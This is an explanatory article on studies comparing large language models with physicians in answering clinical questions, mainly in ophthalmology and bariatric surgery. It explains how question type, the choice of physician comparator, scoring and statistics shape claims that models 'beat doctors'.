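# Do large language models outperform medical experts on clinical question answering? Conflicting findings and how to interpret them

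## What the studies compare

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions written in ordinary language. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM. Medical researchers soon began comparing LLMs' and physicians' answers to clinical questions, with conflicting results.

In *Assessing the Role of the Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) in Alzheimer's Disease*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had neurologists rate answers to common questions about the disease. The neurologists gave the LLM answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 and other neurologists' answers 3.9. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did much worse in bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. Its recommendations on ten written patient cases matched the opinion of thirty surgeons only about 30% of the time, and changed in four of the ten cases when the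 researchers asked again in a second conversation. Its results on an ophthalmology exam were in between. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did about as well as doctors in specialist training (69% of questions right, against a median of 68%) but worse than fully qualified eye specialists (median 76%).

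These results do not strictly contradict one another. The researchers tested different tasks, such as explaining dementia to a worried family, deciding whether and how to operate, and choosing one of four answers, and they judged success in different ways. What "the model beat the doctors" means in a given study depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### The models

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words from books, articles and websites. They then refine it, partly with feedback from people, until it gives usable answers to questions. The models in the early medical studies generally relied on their training and looked nothing up, so they could give a wrong dose or an invented reference as fluently as a correct one. These models also pick words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer when asked again.

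GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", OpenAI's name for its series of LLMs. ChatGPT is the chatbot, and the GPT models generate its answers. It launched with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so when a paper reports only what "ChatGPT" answered, it may not be clear which model was tested. On the eye examination, GPT-3.5 got 48% of the questions right, 21 percentage points lower than GPT-4.

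OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with a successor on April 30, 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*. Researchers and software companies could still use the old models through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining standard versions of both. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI switched off the GPT-4 versions that day. Anyone who now wants to repeat one of the early studies has to use a different model, and will probably get a different result. CRSToday Europe (2026), a trade publication for eye surgeons, reported that some newer LLMs score above the best human candidates on questions from the same specialist eye examination. The finding that GPT-4 ranked between trainees and experts therefore describes LLMs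 as of 2023. The way researchers set up these comparisons has changed much less than the models.

### A comparison, step by step

The Alzheimer's study is a good one to follow because its design is typical and Zeng and colleagues described each stage of it.

Researchers choose the questions for these studies. For example, Zeng and colleagues collected common questions from the publications of dementia associations and removed any that were repetitive, ambiguous or open to personal interpretation. After three rounds of discussion among experts, they had 14 questions on topics ranging from risk factors and diagnosis to medication and daily care.

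Thirunavukarasu and colleagues took a 90-question mock paper from a textbook for the British specialist examination and dropped three questions because they contained images or tables that the chatbots could not process. They chose a textbook that is not freely available online to guard against contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training text and the model can recall the answers without working them out.

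Questions drawn from a single source can still be unevenly split between types. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compares six LLMs on 50 questions derived from a German guideline on mouth cancer. Of these, 22 ask for facts and 17 for the guideline's recommendations, while only six ask for a clinical decision and five describe a patient. A high average score on such a set mostly reflects knowledge of the guideline.

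**Collecting the answers.** Researchers choose which model to ask, how to ask it, and which doctors' answers or scores to compare it with. These doctors are called the physician comparator. Zeng and colleagues typed each question into a fresh chat so that earlier exchanges could not affect the reply. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in both English and Chinese, producing four model answers per question. Four neurologists, each with at least five years' experience and a post at a top-grade Chinese hospital, answered the same 14 questions. This gave 112 answers, half from the models and half from the neurologists.

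Small choices in how a study tests doctors and models can affect the result. The doctors who sat the eye examination worked without textbooks or the internet. When ChatGPT gave no definite answer to a question, the researchers asked again, up to three times. Zeng and colleagues list time constraints among the possible reasons their neurologists scored lower than the models.

Even the model a study tested can be unclear. One paper lists the May 3 version of ChatGPT but gives April 10, 2023, as the date the ratings were finished. At least one date must be wrong, and OpenAI updated its models often enough in those months for the difference to matter.

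Scoring questions with one correct option requires no judgment, so Thirunavukarasu and colleagues marked the examination against the textbook's answer key. Free-text answers need people to rate them, and these raters should not be the physicians who wrote the answers. In the Alzheimer's study, five other neurologists and five relatives of patients did the rating.

Raters may favor or penalize an answer if they know a machine wrote it, so some studies blind them to whether each answer came from a model or a person. Zeng and colleagues, for example, deleted every mention of AI from the model answers and labeled all the answers with random codes. Even then, a rater who has used ChatGPT may recognize its style. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, which used radiation oncology questions, the researchers shuffled the answers, hid their sources, and asked the raters to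 guess whether a human or an AI had written each one. Few studies include this check, though it takes little effort and shows whether the blinding worked.

Raters usually score answers on a Likert scale, a short numbered scale with a phrase attached to each number. In the Alzheimer's study, raters responded to favorable statements about an answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other teams use a scale from "very bad" to "very good". These scores are subjective, and two raters with the same opinion of an answer might give it different numbers, such as a 3 and a 4.

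What the raters are scoring varies too:

- *Accuracy* is whether the statements in an answer are correct. "Cholinesterase inhibitors ease some symptoms of Alzheimer's disease but do not stop it" is accurate.
- *Comprehensiveness* is how much of the relevant information an answer covers. As a full reply to "What can be done for someone with Alzheimer's disease?", the same sentence would score badly, since it leaves out exercise, cognitive stimulation and support for the family.
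- *Guideline concordance* is agreement with a published clinical guideline. An answer that suggests an opioid for diabetic nerve pain fails on this count if the guideline advises against opioids, even if everything it states about the drug is true.

A long answer has an advantage on comprehensiveness but not on accuracy, so an overall score that averages the two can reward length.

Studies also define accuracy differently. *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* defines it as consistency with established scientific knowledge. In *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, ten German geriatricians rated how correct a statement seemed in light of their own expertise, and the researchers cautioned that these ratings were not a check against guidelines. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented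 advice*, on diabetic nerve pain, scored accuracy and guideline concordance separately and prepared reference material for each question. An "accuracy of 4.3" can therefore be based on a check against a written standard or on the average impression of a few specialists.

To compare the model's results with the experts', researchers choose a statistical test and a threshold, ideally before they see the data. The test gives a p value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally good. By convention, a p value below 0.05 is statistically significant. Zeng and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the ratings from lowest to highest and checks whether one group's ratings tend to rank higher than expected by chance. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the numbers of right and wrong answers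 with those expected if both sides were equally likely to be right. The p value depends on the number of questions and raters as well as the size of the gap, so a trivial gap can be significant in a huge study while a large gap in a small study is not.

### Scoring higher, showing no difference, and being equivalent

A test of this kind can support the claim that the model scored higher than the physicians by more than chance would explain. A non-significant result means only that the researchers detected no difference, and they may have had too few questions or raters to detect a real one. Showing that the model and physicians are equivalent requires evidence that any gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, which takes a differently designed test.

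In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians rated reports on difficult medical questions without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them. The overall ratings did not differ significantly (median 4.0 for both, p = 0.10). But on individual items, the physicians rated the human reports significantly higher for reliability, new information and clarity.

Thirunavukarasu and colleagues wrote "equivalent" wherever their test found no significant difference. They therefore classed a specialist who beat GPT-4 by six questions out of 87 as its equivalent, and another who beat it by 12 as better. If the exam had been longer, the same percentage lead might well have been significant for the first specialist too.

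News coverage blurs the claims further. The University of Cambridge announced the eye study under the headline *Artificial intelligence beats doctors in accurately assessing eye problems* (2024). That was true of the two junior doctors with no specialist training, who got 44% and 41% of the questions right, but not of the specialists. Further down, the university noted that the best doctors had scored higher than GPT-4. The optometry magazine OT included the qualifier in its headline, *AI beats non-specialist doctors in detecting eye problems* (2024). The accounts described the same 87 questions but differed in which doctors they meant by "doctors".

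### Answering a question and treating a patient

In the eye study, GPT-4 read short descriptions of cases and chose among four options, one of which was always correct. Future Care Capital, a British charity, summed up the study by calling the model "better at diagnosing eye conditions than most doctors" in *Artificial intelligence performs better than doctors, studies find* (2024), although the model had not diagnosed any patients.

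The writer of an examination question has already done much of the work of diagnosis by deciding which symptoms matter, leaving out most of the others, and reporting the test results that point to the answer. A doctor in a clinic has to get the history from a patient who may forget things or play them down, examine the eye, decide which tests to order, and agree on a treatment that the patient will follow. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues acknowledge that examination performance is an unvalidated indicator of clinical aptitude, and that a score like a specialist's does not show that an LLM can communicate with patients or contribute safely to decisions.

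Rated free-text answers are closer to practice, since patients do ask such questions, but they still don't test care itself. In the study of chatbots on diabetic nerve pain, the researchers acknowledged that they examined only written replies to hypothetical enquiries, and did not measure whether patients understood the replies or whether anyone's health improved. The bariatric cases are closer still, because the surgeons and the model had to make a recommendation for a particular patient, but that patient existed only on paper and nobody could ask a follow-up question.

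That last restriction may have made the models of 2023 look better than they were. Zeng and colleagues observe that when a question was ambiguous, GPT could not ask what the person meant, whereas a neurologist would have asked. Their own comparison could hardly have shown this weakness, because they had removed the ambiguous questions beforehand.

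## The questions: bariatric surgery from patient queries to treatment decisions

Researchers have asked LLMs very different kinds of questions about bariatric surgery, so it is a good specialty for seeing how much the type of question matters. Most patients have one of two operations. In a sleeve gastrectomy, surgeons remove most of the stomach and leave a narrow tube. In a gastric bypass, they make a small pouch at the top of the stomach and connect it to a lower part of the small intestine. Patients want to know what to expect before and after surgery, while surgeons have to decide who should have an operation and which one.

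*The application of large language models in bariatric surgery* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Thirteen dealt with information for patients, four with treatment decisions and two with examination questions. The models generally did well at providing information, but on treatment decisions their agreement with experts, or with what surgeons had done, was usually below 40%. Researchers tested GPT-4 on both patient information and treatment decisions, so the use of a weaker model for treatment decisions does not explain the gap.

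### Questions from patients

In 2023, a US team collected 151 questions from the website of the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery (ASMBS), the online encyclopedia MedlinePlus and two Facebook support groups. They entered each question into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Two bariatric surgeons graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The top grade, "comprehensive", meant that a specialist would have nothing to add if a patient asked the question. The lower grades, in descending order, were for answers that were correct but incomplete, partly incorrect, and completely incorrect.

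GPT-3.5 earned the top grade on 131 questions (86.8%). It did best on eligibility and choice of procedure (93.8%) and worse on recovery, risks and complications (85.3%). Four answers were completely incorrect. Its answer about scars described open surgery, although surgeons now usually operate through small incisions. It also produced the false claim that a straw can carry fluids past the smaller stomach and into the intestines.

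Surgeons graded GPT-3.5's answers, but no physicians answered the questions, so the surgeons' approval doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 did better or worse than a surgeon would have. The researchers also reworded questions that called for a personal answer, such as "How will bariatric surgery change my lifespan?", in general terms. That probably made the questions easier, because a model can answer a general question without knowing anything about the person asking.

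The team entered every question twice, in separate chats, to test reproducibility. They counted 137 of the 151 pairs of answers (90.7%) as reproducible, but their definition was generous. Two answers counted as different only if one was free of errors and the other was not, so a comprehensive answer and an incomplete one could still count as reproducible. For the other 14 questions, one chat gave an error-free answer and the other gave a faulty one.

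Even for patient questions, a stricter standard gives a worse result. Guo and colleagues describe a Turkish study that compared GPT-3.5's advice on eating after surgery with clinical guidelines. Only 12 of 27 answers (44.4%) were fully consistent with the guidelines. In one error, the model classed leafy greens as a high-protein food.

### The ceiling effect

The US team returned to the same 151 questions in July 2023, entering them into both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One experienced bariatric surgeon compared the two answers to each question. The surgeon found them similarly accurate on 133 questions (88.1%) and GPT-4's answer more accurate on only 13. The surgeon rated GPT-4's answer more comprehensive on 55 questions (36.4%) and less comprehensive on 15. Again, no physicians answered the questions.

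GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on these questions, although it had beaten GPT-3.5 by wide margins on the eye examination and on some surgical ones. The small gap is probably a ceiling effect, in which scores near the top of a scale leave little room for real differences to show. GPT-3.5 had earned the top grade on all but 20 of these questions in the first study, so even a flawless successor could have improved on only 20 grades.

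The direct comparison between answers avoided part of this problem. GPT-4 gave the fuller answer to 55 questions, but GPT-3.5 had missed the top grade on only 20. GPT-4 therefore gave the fuller answer to at least 35 questions on which surgeons had earlier judged that GPT-3.5 left nothing to add. The follow-up used new GPT-3.5 answers, so the match is not exact, but the top grade evidently covered answers of quite different quality. For example, GPT-4's answer on preparing for surgery included psychosocial considerations that GPT-3.5's left out.

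A ceiling effect can mislead in the same way when a study compares a model with physicians. If the questions are so easy that both score close to the maximum, the study will probably find no difference, even if there is a large gap on harder questions. Two averages of 4.8 out of 5, for example, are weak evidence that the model and the physicians are equally good, because the scale has little room left to separate them.

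### When specialists answer the patients too

Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, included a physician comparison, which the US studies lacked. They collected 200 questions from patient support groups and clinic visits in Germany and kept the patients' own wording. Two bariatric experts answered them, as did GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. A third expert rated the quality of each answer without knowing its source, and 189 patients each compared the answers to a set of ten questions.

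Among the patients, 64.9% preferred GPT-4o's answers, 18.5% preferred the experts', and the rest rated them equally. They scored the model higher on completeness (4.5 against 3.4 out of 5) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2). The difference in clarity was much smaller (4.8 against 4.6), partly because the experts' score was already near the top of the scale.

Answer length explains some of this. GPT-4o's answers averaged 607 characters, while the experts' averaged 262 and took about a minute and a half each. When a patient asked how much to drink after surgery, the expert gave only the amounts, while the model also advised taking small sips and avoiding carbonated drinks. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* also found that chatbots scored higher than clinicians on questions about sleeve gastrectomy, and the conditions of answering again matter to the result.

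The blinded expert's ratings varied with question difficulty. On easy questions, the expert gave the top score for overall quality to 89.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 61.9% of the specialists'. On medium questions, the figures were 83.3% and 61.1%. The difference on the 13 hard questions was not significant, but with so few questions, only a very large gap would have been detectable.

One of the hard questions came from a patient who had needed a second operation, had lost 20 kg quickly and then almost nothing more, and wanted to know why. A good answer depends on the details of the operations, the patient's diet and probably some test results, which neither the model nor the specialists had. Writing fluent general advice helps a model less here than on a question about protein intake.

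The expert found GPT-4o and the specialists similarly accurate at every level of difficulty. Thirteen of GPT-4o's answers and nine of the specialists' needed correction. One of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. Another presented the gastric band, an adjustable ring around the stomach, as an alternative to a bypass or sleeve without mentioning that surgeons now rarely use it. On this evidence, GPT-4o's advantage was that its answers were fuller and warmer, and there is no sign that it knew more about bariatric surgery than the specialists.

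### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions reduce the influence of length and tone, because the model only has to pick the right option. *Performance of artificial intelligence in bariatric surgery* (Lee, Tessier and colleagues) tested three models on 200 such questions from the ASMBS textbook. GPT-4 answered 83.0% correctly, ahead of Google's Bard (76.0%) and Microsoft's Bing (65.0%). It did especially well on complications, with 91.7% correct.

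It is hard to say how good 83.0% is, because no surgeons took the test. The eye specialists took an examination in a different field, so their scores are not a useful comparison. Bariatric surgeons might score well above 83% on their own society's textbook questions, or below it if the questions cover details they normally look up.

The question format can also change how the models compare with one another. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the same three chatbots answered guideline-based questions in their own words. GPT-4 answered appropriately 85.7% of the time and Bard 74.3%, close to their multiple-choice scores, but Bing did so only 25.7% of the time. The two sets contained different questions, so the format may not fully explain the difference. Still, unlike free-text questions, multiple-choice questions show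 the chatbot the correct answer and let it score by guessing.

For *Performance of Large Language Models in Metabolic Bariatric Surgery*, El-Masry, El-Mezayen and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 multiple-choice and two-option questions from international guidelines and gave them to six models, including GPT-3.5. ChatGPT-4o scored highest (66.0%) and a DeepSeek model lowest (60.0%), but the differences between the models were not significant.

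One likely reason for this result is the small size of the test, since a difference of six questions in a hundred could easily arise by chance. The models may also have had similar gaps in their knowledge. A ceiling effect cannot explain the result, because every model got at least a third of the questions wrong. On average, the models did worst on questions about preparing patients for surgery (52.0% correct) and best on questions about who should and should not have it (78.7%). They got 69.1% of the two-option questions right, though guessing would give about 50%.

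### Treatment decisions

Models did much worse when asked to choose a treatment, as in the ten-case study from the previous section. An international team wrote the cases, which ranged from simple to complex, and surveyed the thirty surgeons in the summer of 2023.

GPT-4 matched the surgeons in only about 30% of cases. It recommended surgery for 60% of the patients, while the surgeons considered 90% suitable. The model and the surgeons agreed in cases involving endometriosis and acid reflux, and disagreed in cases involving stomach cancer or precancerous changes in the stomach lining.

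In the cancer cases, choosing a treatment can require connecting several facts. After a gastric bypass, most of the stomach stays in the body, but an ordinary endoscope, the camera that doctors use to look for tumors, can't reach it. An operation that leaves the stomach easier to examine, or removes more of it, may therefore be better for a patient at higher risk of stomach cancer. A model can state each of these facts correctly when asked and still fail to connect them when given a particular patient's case.

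GPT-4 also gave different recommendations in its two conversations for four of the ten cases, so in each of those at least one recommendation had to differ from the surgeons' choice. This 60% consistency is not directly comparable with the 90.7% for patient questions, because the US team counted two quite different answers as reproducible if both were free of errors. But the tasks do differ. A model can explain protein intake in many good ways, so its answers can vary harmlessly, whereas a small change in how it weighs a surgical case can switch its recommendation from a sleeve to a bypass.

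Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Vedder and colleagues used 0.7, which allows some variety. A low temperature makes a model more consistent but not more accurate, since it can give the same bad recommendation every time. Results at a low temperature also don't show the variation that ordinary ChatGPT users see, because those users cannot change the setting.

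In *Evaluating the Concordance of ChatGPT and Physician Recommendations for Bariatric Surgery*, Kahlon, Sleet and colleagues (2024) gave five patient scenarios to ChatGPT and to ASMBS-accredited surgeons and checked both sets of recommendations against the society's guidelines. ChatGPT followed the guidelines 60% of the time and the surgeons 100%. They largely agreed on the three simpler scenarios but disagreed on the complex ones.

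Five scenarios is a very small sample. Liu and colleagues report kappa values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between ChatGPT and the surgeons was 0.37 in one run and 0.28 in the other. The confidence intervals stretched from below zero to above 0.8, so the data are consistent with anything from no real agreement to almost perfect agreement. The surgeons' perfect score should also be read in light of their accreditation by the society that wrote the guidelines.

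Results from real patients depend less on a few invented cases. López-González, Sánchez-Cordero and colleagues, in *Innovative advances in bariatric surgery*, gave GPT-4 the records of 161 candidates for surgery at a hospital near Barcelona, including age, medical history, body mass index and test results. The model had the same clinical information as the surgeon and had to name the best operation. It chose the same operation as the hospital for 34.16% of patients.

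The hospital's surgeons used a flowchart that starts with age and body mass index, then considers diabetes, reflux disease, previous surgery, plans for pregnancy and other factors. Guo and colleagues point out that surgical choices vary between centers, so a single hospital's practice may be a biased standard. Surgeons elsewhere might also have disagreed with the flowchart fairly often, but the study did not measure this. Local custom is unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's disagreement with the flowchart, though. Hospitals with different habits would still tend to respond to the same patient features, but GPT-4's recommendations had almost no statistical relationship with the operations the flowchart selected.

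In a later study of 283 patients, which Liu and colleagues summarize, ChatGPT matched clinical decisions 20.0% of the time. With 412 scientific articles to draw on, it matched 25.8%, still barely better than chance. Guo and colleagues note that its recommendations resembled the worldwide mix of operations more than they reflected the individual patients. That may be why the articles helped so little, since they added evidence about patients in general, which the model was already weak at applying to a single person.

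The ten-case survey and both studies of real patients treated the surgeons' choices as the right answers, so the model could match the surgeons but not outperform them. If GPT-4 had recommended a better operation, the researchers would have counted it as a disagreement. To find out who chose better, they would have had to follow patients for years and compare weight loss and complications.

### Why patients' questions suit a model better

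Part of the explanation is the amount of text available. Hospitals, medical societies and patient groups have answered common questions about bariatric surgery many times, so an LLM's training data can contain many versions of the right answer. Far less text explains why a surgeon chose a bypass for a particular patient with diabetes, a hernia and a previous abdominal operation, because much of that reasoning is never written down or stays in a confidential record.

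General advice is also often enough to answer a patient's question. A patient who asks about protein can use an answer that applies to nearly everyone, and the model can add a suggestion to check with the surgical team without making that answer less useful. But a surgeon has to commit to one operation. Liu and colleagues list factors in that choice, including reflux, nutritional risk, the risks of anesthesia, the patient's preferences, insurance and the experience of the local team. Some of these factors favor different operations, and a written case may leave several of them out.

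Models appear to do much better on questions about general principles, even when the subject is treatment. In *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* (2025), Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues asked eleven LLMs to agree or disagree with 31 statements from an international expert consensus on combining weight-loss drugs with surgery. The models' answers matched the experts' 93% of the time.

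This was an easy test to do well on. The statements came from a published consensus, so a program that always answered "agree" would have scored very well. One statement was that clinical obesity is a disease that requires treatment, and several others called for more research. Only 74% of the experts agreed with a statement about combining drugs with endoscopic treatments, but all eleven models did. Kermansaravi and colleagues warn that the high agreement may only reflect overlap between the published evidence and the models' training data or search results.

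### Newer models on guideline questions

In *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation*, Hany, Zidan and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful comparisons in the field. They asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 questions, from choosing a procedure to managing complications years later. They hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the answers to each question. Ninety-three bariatric surgeons in 49 countries, all with at least ten years' experience, then scored each answer from 0 (inaccurate) to 3 (fully in line with guidelines).

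DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.44, ChatGPT-4o 1.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.63. The differences were statistically significant, and the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and the other two was large for a three-point scale. The abstract reports that 80% of DeepSeek-V3's ratings were fully in line with guidelines, but this figure is the share of questions (24 of 30) on which the surgeons' median rating was 3. The share of individual ratings that were 3s could have been well below 80% with the same average. The paper's text gives 24 such questions and its table of medians shows 23, but this does not affect the ranking.

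No physicians answered the questions, so the study ranks the models against each other but cannot show whether any would match a surgeon. The questions were about types of patient, such as adolescents or people with previous abdominal surgery, rather than individuals with complete records. They were harder than the 2023 patient questions but easier than choosing an operation for one of the 161 patients near Barcelona. The researchers set the temperature to zero and collected one answer per question, so the results do not show how much the answers would vary in ordinary use.

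DeepSeek-V3's lead may not carry over to other tasks. A DeepSeek model came last among the six that El-Masry and colleagues tested, though not by a significant margin. Guo and colleagues also describe a comparison of patient education materials in which ChatGPT's were clearly better than DeepSeek's. Scores also depend on the graders. An earlier team gave GPT-4 the same 30 questions, and half its answers earned the highest rating. In the 2026 study, the newer ChatGPT-4o earned a median of 3 on none of them, or on one if the study's table is right. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the different panel of surgeons probably graded more strictly.

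Hany and colleagues collected the answers on February 3, 2025, so even this 2026 paper describes models that are almost two years old. Its ranking of the models is already out of date, but its findings about question type will stay useful longer. The table groups the bariatric results by what the researchers asked.

| Question type | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 151 common patient questions | No physicians; surgeons graded the answers | GPT-3.5 comprehensive on 86.8%, reproducible on 90.7% |
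| The same 151 questions | GPT-3.5; no physicians | GPT-4 similarly accurate on 88.1%, more comprehensive on 36.4% |
| 27 patient questions on nutrition after surgery | Clinical guidelines | GPT-3.5 fully consistent on 44.4% |
| 200 patient questions (Vedder and colleagues) | Two bariatric experts | 64.9% of patients preferred GPT-4o, 18.5% the experts |
| 200 textbook multiple-choice questions (Lee and colleagues) | Answer key; no physicians | GPT-4 83.0%, Bard 76.0%, Bing 65.0% |
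| 100 closed questions from guidelines (El-Masry and colleagues) | Expert consensus answers | Six models at 60.0% to 66.0%, no significant difference |
| 30 open questions on guidelines (Hany and colleagues) | No physicians; 93 surgeons scored the answers | DeepSeek-V3 2.44 out of 3, ChatGPT-4o 1.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.63 |
| 31 general statements on treatment (Kermansaravi and colleagues) | Expert consensus | Eleven models agreed 93% of the time |
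| Ten written cases | Thirty surgeons | GPT-4 matched them in about 30% of cases; its two conversations differed in 40% |
| Five written cases (Kahlon and colleagues) | Surgeons and ASMBS guidelines | ChatGPT followed the guidelines 60% of the time, surgeons 100% |
| 161 real patients (López-González and colleagues) | The hospital's choice of operation | GPT-4 matched it for 34.16% |
| 283 real patients | Actual clinical decisions | ChatGPT matched 20.0%, or 25.8% after receiving 412 articles |

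## The physicians: surgical examinations and specialists at different levels of training

In most of the bariatric studies, no physicians answered the same questions as the model. When physicians do take part, the result depends heavily on who they are. The gap in examination scores between a newly qualified doctor and a senior specialist can be larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the same model can outscore one doctor but not the other.

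### One score, ten doctors

The ophthalmology examination shows this clearly, because Thirunavukarasu and colleagues published every participant's score. Doctors in Britain must pass the real examination to qualify fully as eye specialists. Five specialists who had already passed it took the mock paper, along with three doctors in ophthalmology training and two junior doctors who had not started specialist training. The researchers also tested other LLMs, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA.

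| Test taker | Correct out of 87 | Percentage | p value for the gap with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 78 | 90% | below 0.01 |
| Specialist 5 | 72 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Specialist 3 | 66 | 76% | 0.31 |
| Trainee 1 | 63 | 72% | 0.62 |
| **GPT-4** | **60** | **69%** | |
| Specialist 4 | 60 | 69% | 1.00 |
| Trainee 3 | 59 | 68% | 0.87 |
| Trainee 2 | 57 | 66% | 0.63 |
| Specialist 2 | 56 | 64% | 0.52 |
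| PaLM 2 | 49 | 56% | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 48% | 0.01 |
| Junior doctor 1 | 38 | 44% | below 0.01 |
| Junior doctor 2 | 36 | 41% | below 0.01 |
| LLaMA | 28 | 32% | below 0.01 |

GPT-4 answered 60 questions correctly, which supports three different headlines. It "beats doctors" because it outscored the junior doctors by 22 and 24 questions, "matches trainees" because its score fell within their range of 57 to 63, and is "below expert level" because it scored six below the specialists' median of 66. All three are accurate, but they leave out that GPT-4 outscored one specialist and tied with another.

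The median trainee answered 59 of the 87 questions correctly, or 68%. The paper's abstract mislabels the trainees' numbers of correct answers as percentages, giving a median of 59% and a range of 57% to 63%. Those percentages would wrongly put GPT-4 ten points ahead of the trainees.

The groups were also small. The specialists' scores ranged from 64% to 90%, and one specialist did worse than all three trainees. The two groups did not differ significantly. If the expert group had included only the specialists who got 56, 60 and 66 questions right, its median would have equaled GPT-4's score. With only the three highest scorers, the median would have been 72, and GPT-4 would have looked clearly worse.

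Candidates for the real examination, a much larger comparison group, averaged 66% between 2017 and 2022. The average pass mark over the same period was just under 64%, so GPT-4 would normally have passed with its 69%. But across all 347 usable questions in the textbook, GPT-4 got only 61.7% right. The doctors answered only the mock paper, so it isn't clear whether people would also have found the rest of the book harder.

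Test-takers with similar totals can also differ in what they know. All four models got the same nine questions wrong, but the specialist who tied with GPT-4 answered eight of those nine correctly. That specialist got only six of the 12 neuro-ophthalmology questions right, while GPT-4 got 11.

### Comparing a model with a crowd

GPT-4 did better than people in a much larger test in the same specialty. *Comparative performance of humans versus GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5* (Taloni, Borselli and colleagues, 2023) used 1,023 multiple-choice questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's website. GPT-4 got 82.4% right, humans averaged 75.7%, and GPT-3.5 got 65.9%. All the differences were significant.

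The human average came from people who had answered the questions on the website. The academy shows what percentage chose each option, but not how many people answered or how much training they had. They may have included residents (doctors in specialist training) as well as practicing ophthalmologists, and some may have looked up answers. GPT-4 could therefore beat this group and still do worse than the median British specialist.

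GPT-4's lead also depended on the subject. It scored about eight points higher than people on diagnosis questions (83.7% against 75.4%) but about the same on the 142 surgery questions (74.6% against 74.7%). Taloni and colleagues suggest that text on specialized surgical techniques may be scarce in the training data, and that surgeons often learn from images and videos, which the models did not have.

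### Surgical question banks

GPT-4 also did relatively badly on surgery in MedMCQA, a public bank of questions from entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training in India. *Stratified Evaluation of GPT's Question Answering in Surgery Reveals Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Murphy Lonergan, Curry and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 23,000 of these questions, covering general surgery, orthopedics, anatomy, and the ear, nose and throat. GPT-3.5 got 53.3% right and GPT-4 got 64.4%. GPT-4 scored 69.5% in an earlier evaluation on the whole bank.

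No physicians answered these questions. If surgeons had, the results would again have depended on which surgeons were chosen, because the questions are written for recent graduates. An experienced knee surgeon may have forgotten much of the general material and could plausibly score lower on them than a new graduate, despite being far better at treating knees.

The researchers asked the models to reply with only a letter, which may have lowered their scores. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination*, GPT-3.5 got 77% of the questions right when it had to justify its choice and 73% when it did not. The difference is only six questions out of 180, so it could be due to chance.

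The same model scored much lower, at 60.5%, when it had to answer without multiple-choice options. Beaulieu-Jones, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar drop in surgery, but only in one of two question banks. They tested GPT-4 on 167 questions from the Surgical Council on Resident Education (SCORE), an American organization, and 112 from a second bank, using both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Surgeons assessed the answers.

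*ChatGPT study prompts questions about clinical applications for large-language-model AI* (Danford, 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 71.3% of the SCORE questions in multiple-choice form and 47.9% in open-ended form. On the second question bank, its scores were similar in both forms, at 67.9% and 66.1%. The journal *Surgery* published the results in January 2024.

Losing the chance to guess explains only part of the SCORE drop. If each question had four options and GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it would have needed to know about 62% of the answers to score 71.3%, so its open-ended score should have been about 62%. The remaining 14 points of the drop probably have other causes. Options can remind a model of the right answer or rule out a plausible wrong one, and a free-text answer can be partly right and still fail. These causes don't explain why the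 second bank's score held up, so the effect of the format seems to depend on the questions.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe GPT-4's multiple-choice performance as "near or above human-level", but their abstract gives no human score. When they repeated questions that GPT-4 had gotten wrong, it changed its answer to 36.4% of them. A surgeon would also lose marks without the answer options, but probably wouldn't change answers that often.

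### Residents, year by year

Orthopedic surgeons in training in the United States take the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination every year for five years, so researchers can compare a model with large groups of doctors at known stages of training.

*Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons* (Russell, Rosen and Vella‐Baldacchino, 2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT got 47% of 207 such questions right. Nationally, that score was at the 40th percentile for first-year residents, the eighth for second-years, and the first for residents in years three to five.

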